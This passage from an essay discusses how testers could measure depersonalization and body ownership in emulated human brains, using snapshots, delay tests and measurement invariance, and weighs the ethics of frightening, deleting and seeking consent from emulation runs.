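A snapshot could replace the group. jefftk points out in *The Impact of Running People on Computers* that backups allow someone to run the same copy of a person repeatedly on different information. Testers could save the emulation just before its first test and start two runs, one that takes the test in both the first and second weeks and one that takes it only in the second. The difference between their second-week scores estimates the effect of having taken the test before. Testers could average the results of several pairs of runs to reduce the noise from the brain model. The same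 comparison would show whether asking someone every week if they feel unreal makes them feel unreal, which testers can't check as directly in biological people.

Snapshots could also be used to measure how much of a score is noise. If 20 runs from one snapshot answered a questionnaire immediately, differences in their scores would come from the answering and not from memory, mood or the events of the week. The spread of those scores would give a lower limit for *s*, which also includes differences between weeks.

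Another test is to add a known fault and see whether the scores fall, as they do in people. In *Trait dissociation is associated with dissociative experiences arising from disrupted multisensory integration*, Moffatt and colleagues (2025) gave 100 healthy volunteers a headset that showed a camera's view of their own arm while they or a researcher brushed it. When the picture was delayed by an extra second for one minute, people reported more derealization and felt less that the body was theirs. In shorter trials with added delays of up to 594 milliseconds, ratings of embodiment fell steadily as the delay grew. All these delays were on top of the equipment's own lag of about 134 milliseconds.

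Expectation may explain part of this, because people could notice the longer delays. The delay at which they were equally likely to call sight and touch matched or mismatched averaged about 290 milliseconds when the researcher did the brushing and about 260 when they brushed themselves. In a test of an emulated person, most of the delays should be shorter than that.

The original person could take the same test before the scan, which would give a scale for the later results. Suppose their ownership rating starts at 6 out of 7 and falls by half a point for every 100 milliseconds of added delay. If the emulated person's rating starts at 5 and falls at the same rate, their body feels about as much their own as the original's did with an extra 200 milliseconds of delay. That equivalent delay would be more useful to engineers than the rating alone.

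If the emulated person's rating starts at 6 and stays there whatever the delay, the high rating is a bad sign, because it apparently doesn't depend on the body. A rating that falls more steeply than the original person's would also be worth investigating, because Moffatt and colleagues found that people with more dissociation in daily life were more sensitive to the delay.

### Would the same score mean the same thing?

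All these comparisons assume that the questionnaire means the same thing before and after the scan. Researchers test this assumption, called measurement invariance, in three steps. They check whether the items still cluster in the same way, then whether each answer rises equally steeply with the hidden feeling (*λ*), and finally whether people with the same level of the feeling give the same answer (*τ*). At each step, they fit one model that lets the two groups of respondents differ and another that requires them to be the same, then check whether the second fits clearly worse. Average scores are comparable only if all three steps succeed.

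One emulated person's answers don't provide enough information to separate the effect of the feeling from the effect of the question's wording. If they answer 5, the feeling might contribute 4 points and the wording 1, or the other way round. The Cambridge scale has 29 items, each with its own *λ* and *τ*.

By a rough calculation, researchers would need about 63 emulated people and as many biological ones to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that one item runs half a standard deviation too high in emulated people, even if the feeling itself were equally strong in both groups. Checking all 29 items, with a stricter threshold to avoid false alarms, would take nearly 130 people in each group. Each emulation would have to be of a different person.

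The delay test can partly answer this question for one person. If added delays changed an item's score before the scan and change it just as much afterward, the item's *λ* is probably unchanged. The test doesn't measure *τ*, however, so an emulated person's score could still rise by a constant amount because they truthfully report their situation.

Until there are enough emulated people, researchers could at least treat rewording a scale as translation. For the Spanish version of the Cambridge scale, two people translated it separately, two others who had not seen the original translated the result back into English, and patients then tried it out. Even between two human languages, the team had to rewrite one item, and many patients struggled with the negatively worded ones. A version for emulated people could go through the same stages, with a second team turning each item back into a question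 for biological people to check whether its meaning has changed.

### The measures side by side

The thresholds below are calculated from the formula and the published reliabilities, and apply to one test before the scan and one after. The embodiment threshold uses alpha, so it is probably too low. The touch task thresholds assume 200 trials in each session and account only for chance variation in the trials.

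| Measure | What it detects | Change it needs | Chief weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual Embodiment Questionnaire, reworded for one body | Weak ownership or control | At least 1.3 standard deviations | People may answer from belief or suggestion |
| Presence items about plausibility | A world that doesn't respond convincingly | Unknown | A low score may simply be accurate |
| Cambridge Depersonalization Scale | Lasting depersonalization or derealization | 0.7 to 2.2 standard deviations (35 to 110 points) | True statements can count as symptoms |
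| CADSS | Detachment at the moment of testing | Unknown | Some items describe the equipment as well as the feeling |
| Clinical interview | Distress, and what the person means by an answer | About 1 standard deviation | Suits a diagnosis better than monthly checks |
| Outgoing nerve signal during a threat | Whether the brain reacts to danger to the body | Unknown | Fades with repetition and reflects more than ownership |
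| Yes-or-no touch task | Sensitivity to delays (*d*′) and readiness to accept the hand (*C*) | About 0.5 in *d*′ or 0.3 in *C* | Can't distinguish weak ownership from caution |
| Premotor activity and the slow posteromedial rhythm | Possible neural signs of ownership and detachment | Unknown | Researchers found both with the help of reports |

Half of the thresholds are unknown, which is the best reason to collect long baselines. Researchers could estimate most of the missing thresholds now by testing a few hundred biological people every month for a year.

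### When the results disagree

When the measures disagree, testers would learn more by listing possible explanations for the results, then running a test that would distinguish between them. Going with the majority would be a mistake because three questionnaires that one person fills in on the same afternoon are all influenced by that person's beliefs, suggestibility and motives, so they provide little more evidence than one.

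Take an emulated person who rates their body as fully their own but shows no reaction when a knife comes toward it. The testers could proceed in this order:

1. Look at the outgoing nerve signal during a sudden clap. If that is flat too, either the arousal system is faulty or the person never reacted much, and the recordings from before the scan will show which.
2. If the clap works, repeat the knife test from a snapshot that predates all earlier knives, in case the person has simply got used to them.
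3. If there is still nothing, throw a ball at their face. Someone who stays calm only because they know that the knife can't hurt them should still flinch.
4. If they don't flinch, add small touch delays and see whether their ownership rating falls. If it stays high, the rating is the result to doubt.

If someone has a high Cambridge score but normal results on everything else, testers should look at the individual items and then interview the person to find out whether the person really feels unreal. If so, the normal threat response should not count as evidence against the feeling, since at least one study found strong bodily responses in patients with depersonalization.

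If the person has full control of their body but little sense of owning it, testers could improve one type of signal at a time, such as touch, joint position or heartbeat, and see which raises ownership. If none does, and the person also felt little ownership of the same body in the headset, the body's appearance may be the problem.

Sometimes an emulated person will score normally on every measure but behave oddly. They might, for example, keep dropping cups with their left hand and never mention it. Some stroke patients are unaware of their own paralysis, so testers should consider that the emulation may be unable to detect its own fault. To check, they could make touch in that hand noticeably worse for a minute and ask whether anything has changed. A person who can detect such faults should notice at once.

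The hardest case is an emulated person who says that something feels wrong when every test result is normal. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest using a "gold standard" model, at the highest possible resolution, to find out how far simpler models can depart from it. Testers could run the person for an hour on a more detailed brain model. If the feeling goes away, the everyday model leaves out something that the tests don't detect. If it doesn't, the person still needs help, and testers should keep looking for the cause despite the normal results.

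### Frightening people in order to test them

Several of these tests are meant to frighten or disorient the subject, which researchers already do to volunteers, mildly and with their consent. *Ethics of brain emulations* (Sandberg, 2014) proposes judging the treatment of emulated animals by analogy with real ones. According to BioEdge, a bioethics news site, this means assuming that an emulation could have all the mental properties of the original and treating it accordingly. Sandberg applies the same standard to emulated people, and told Live Science that a suffering human emulation is "as bad as a human suffering". By that standard, every fright in a series of knife tests counts, even if the emulation in each run has no memory of the others.

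It is harder to say whether testers may then delete those runs. Sandberg leaves open whether an emulated person may volunteer for very painful or even lethal experiments on the understanding that a backup will replace the copy that suffers. Ordinary death is bad partly because it is irreversible, but an emulation could have what Sandberg calls "partial deaths", losing only the memories since its last backup. On this view, deleting a ten-minute run resembles giving a patient a sedative that erases the memory of an operation.

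Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, imagine Emma, an emulation that a company builds from scans of thousands of brains. To make sure she is safe and useful, the company deceives her, erases her memories, puts her through betrayal and bereavement, and deletes many of her copies. Bradley and Saad argue that deleting a copy outright destroys a person, and that treating the surviving copies well can't make up for it, just as a thief can't make up for a theft by giving a stranger a generous present.

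Emma's tests mostly benefit other people, while tests of embodiment and dissociation would be for the emulated person's own health. Bradley and Saad accept that causing suffering may not be wrong when it prevents greater harm, as in much of medicine. But if every run is a separate person, a run that is frightened and then deleted gets none of the benefit. The dispute depends on whether a short run is an episode in one person's life or a short life of its own. The longer a run lasts, the more plausible it is that the run is a life of its own, so testers should keep runs to a few minutes. They should also use touch delays rather than knife threats, and continue the tested run instead of deleting it whenever they can.

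Consent given before the scan solves only part of the problem. An emulation who is the same person as the original can still change their mind, as any volunteer can, and one who is someone else has not been asked. *Sims and Vulnerability* (Chomanski, 2022), which builds on Sandberg's paper, stresses that no emulation can accept or refuse its own creation, which leaves it dependent on others in a way that most adults never are. The original's consent could reasonably cover a few gentle checks on the first day, but testers should ask the emulated person before doing anything more, including using hidden delays or false information.

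Snapshots also complicate consent. Testers could save the emulation just after the person agrees, so that every run begins with the person remembering that they just said yes. But if one run then asks to stop, the next won't know and will agree again. A refusal by any run should end the whole series, because that run had learned what the test was like and the others had not.

Chomanski thinks that protecting emulations depends more on institutions than on individual conscience. To show this, Chomanski imagines a genie offering a man called Balthasar the chance to turn a frozen embryo into a child. Balthasar would control a device in the child's body that can change its personality or kill it. He may accept if everyone in his world always acts justly, but not if they are selfish and cruel. Chomanski concludes that real emulations would be safer under several competing institutions than under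 a single central one. This suggests that testers should not work for the operator, and that an emulated person should be able to take their records to someone else for a second opinion.

Everyone involved should also know in advance what happens after a bad result. Sandberg expects that early scans may produce brain-damaged emulations "we have a duty to take care of", and is unsure whether researchers could put them into storage while trying to make a better version. Koene lists discarding imperfect emulations among the field's open ethical problems. The operator should give the original a written promise to repair or care for the emulation before the original agrees to the scan, so that nobody has a reason to hide symptoms.
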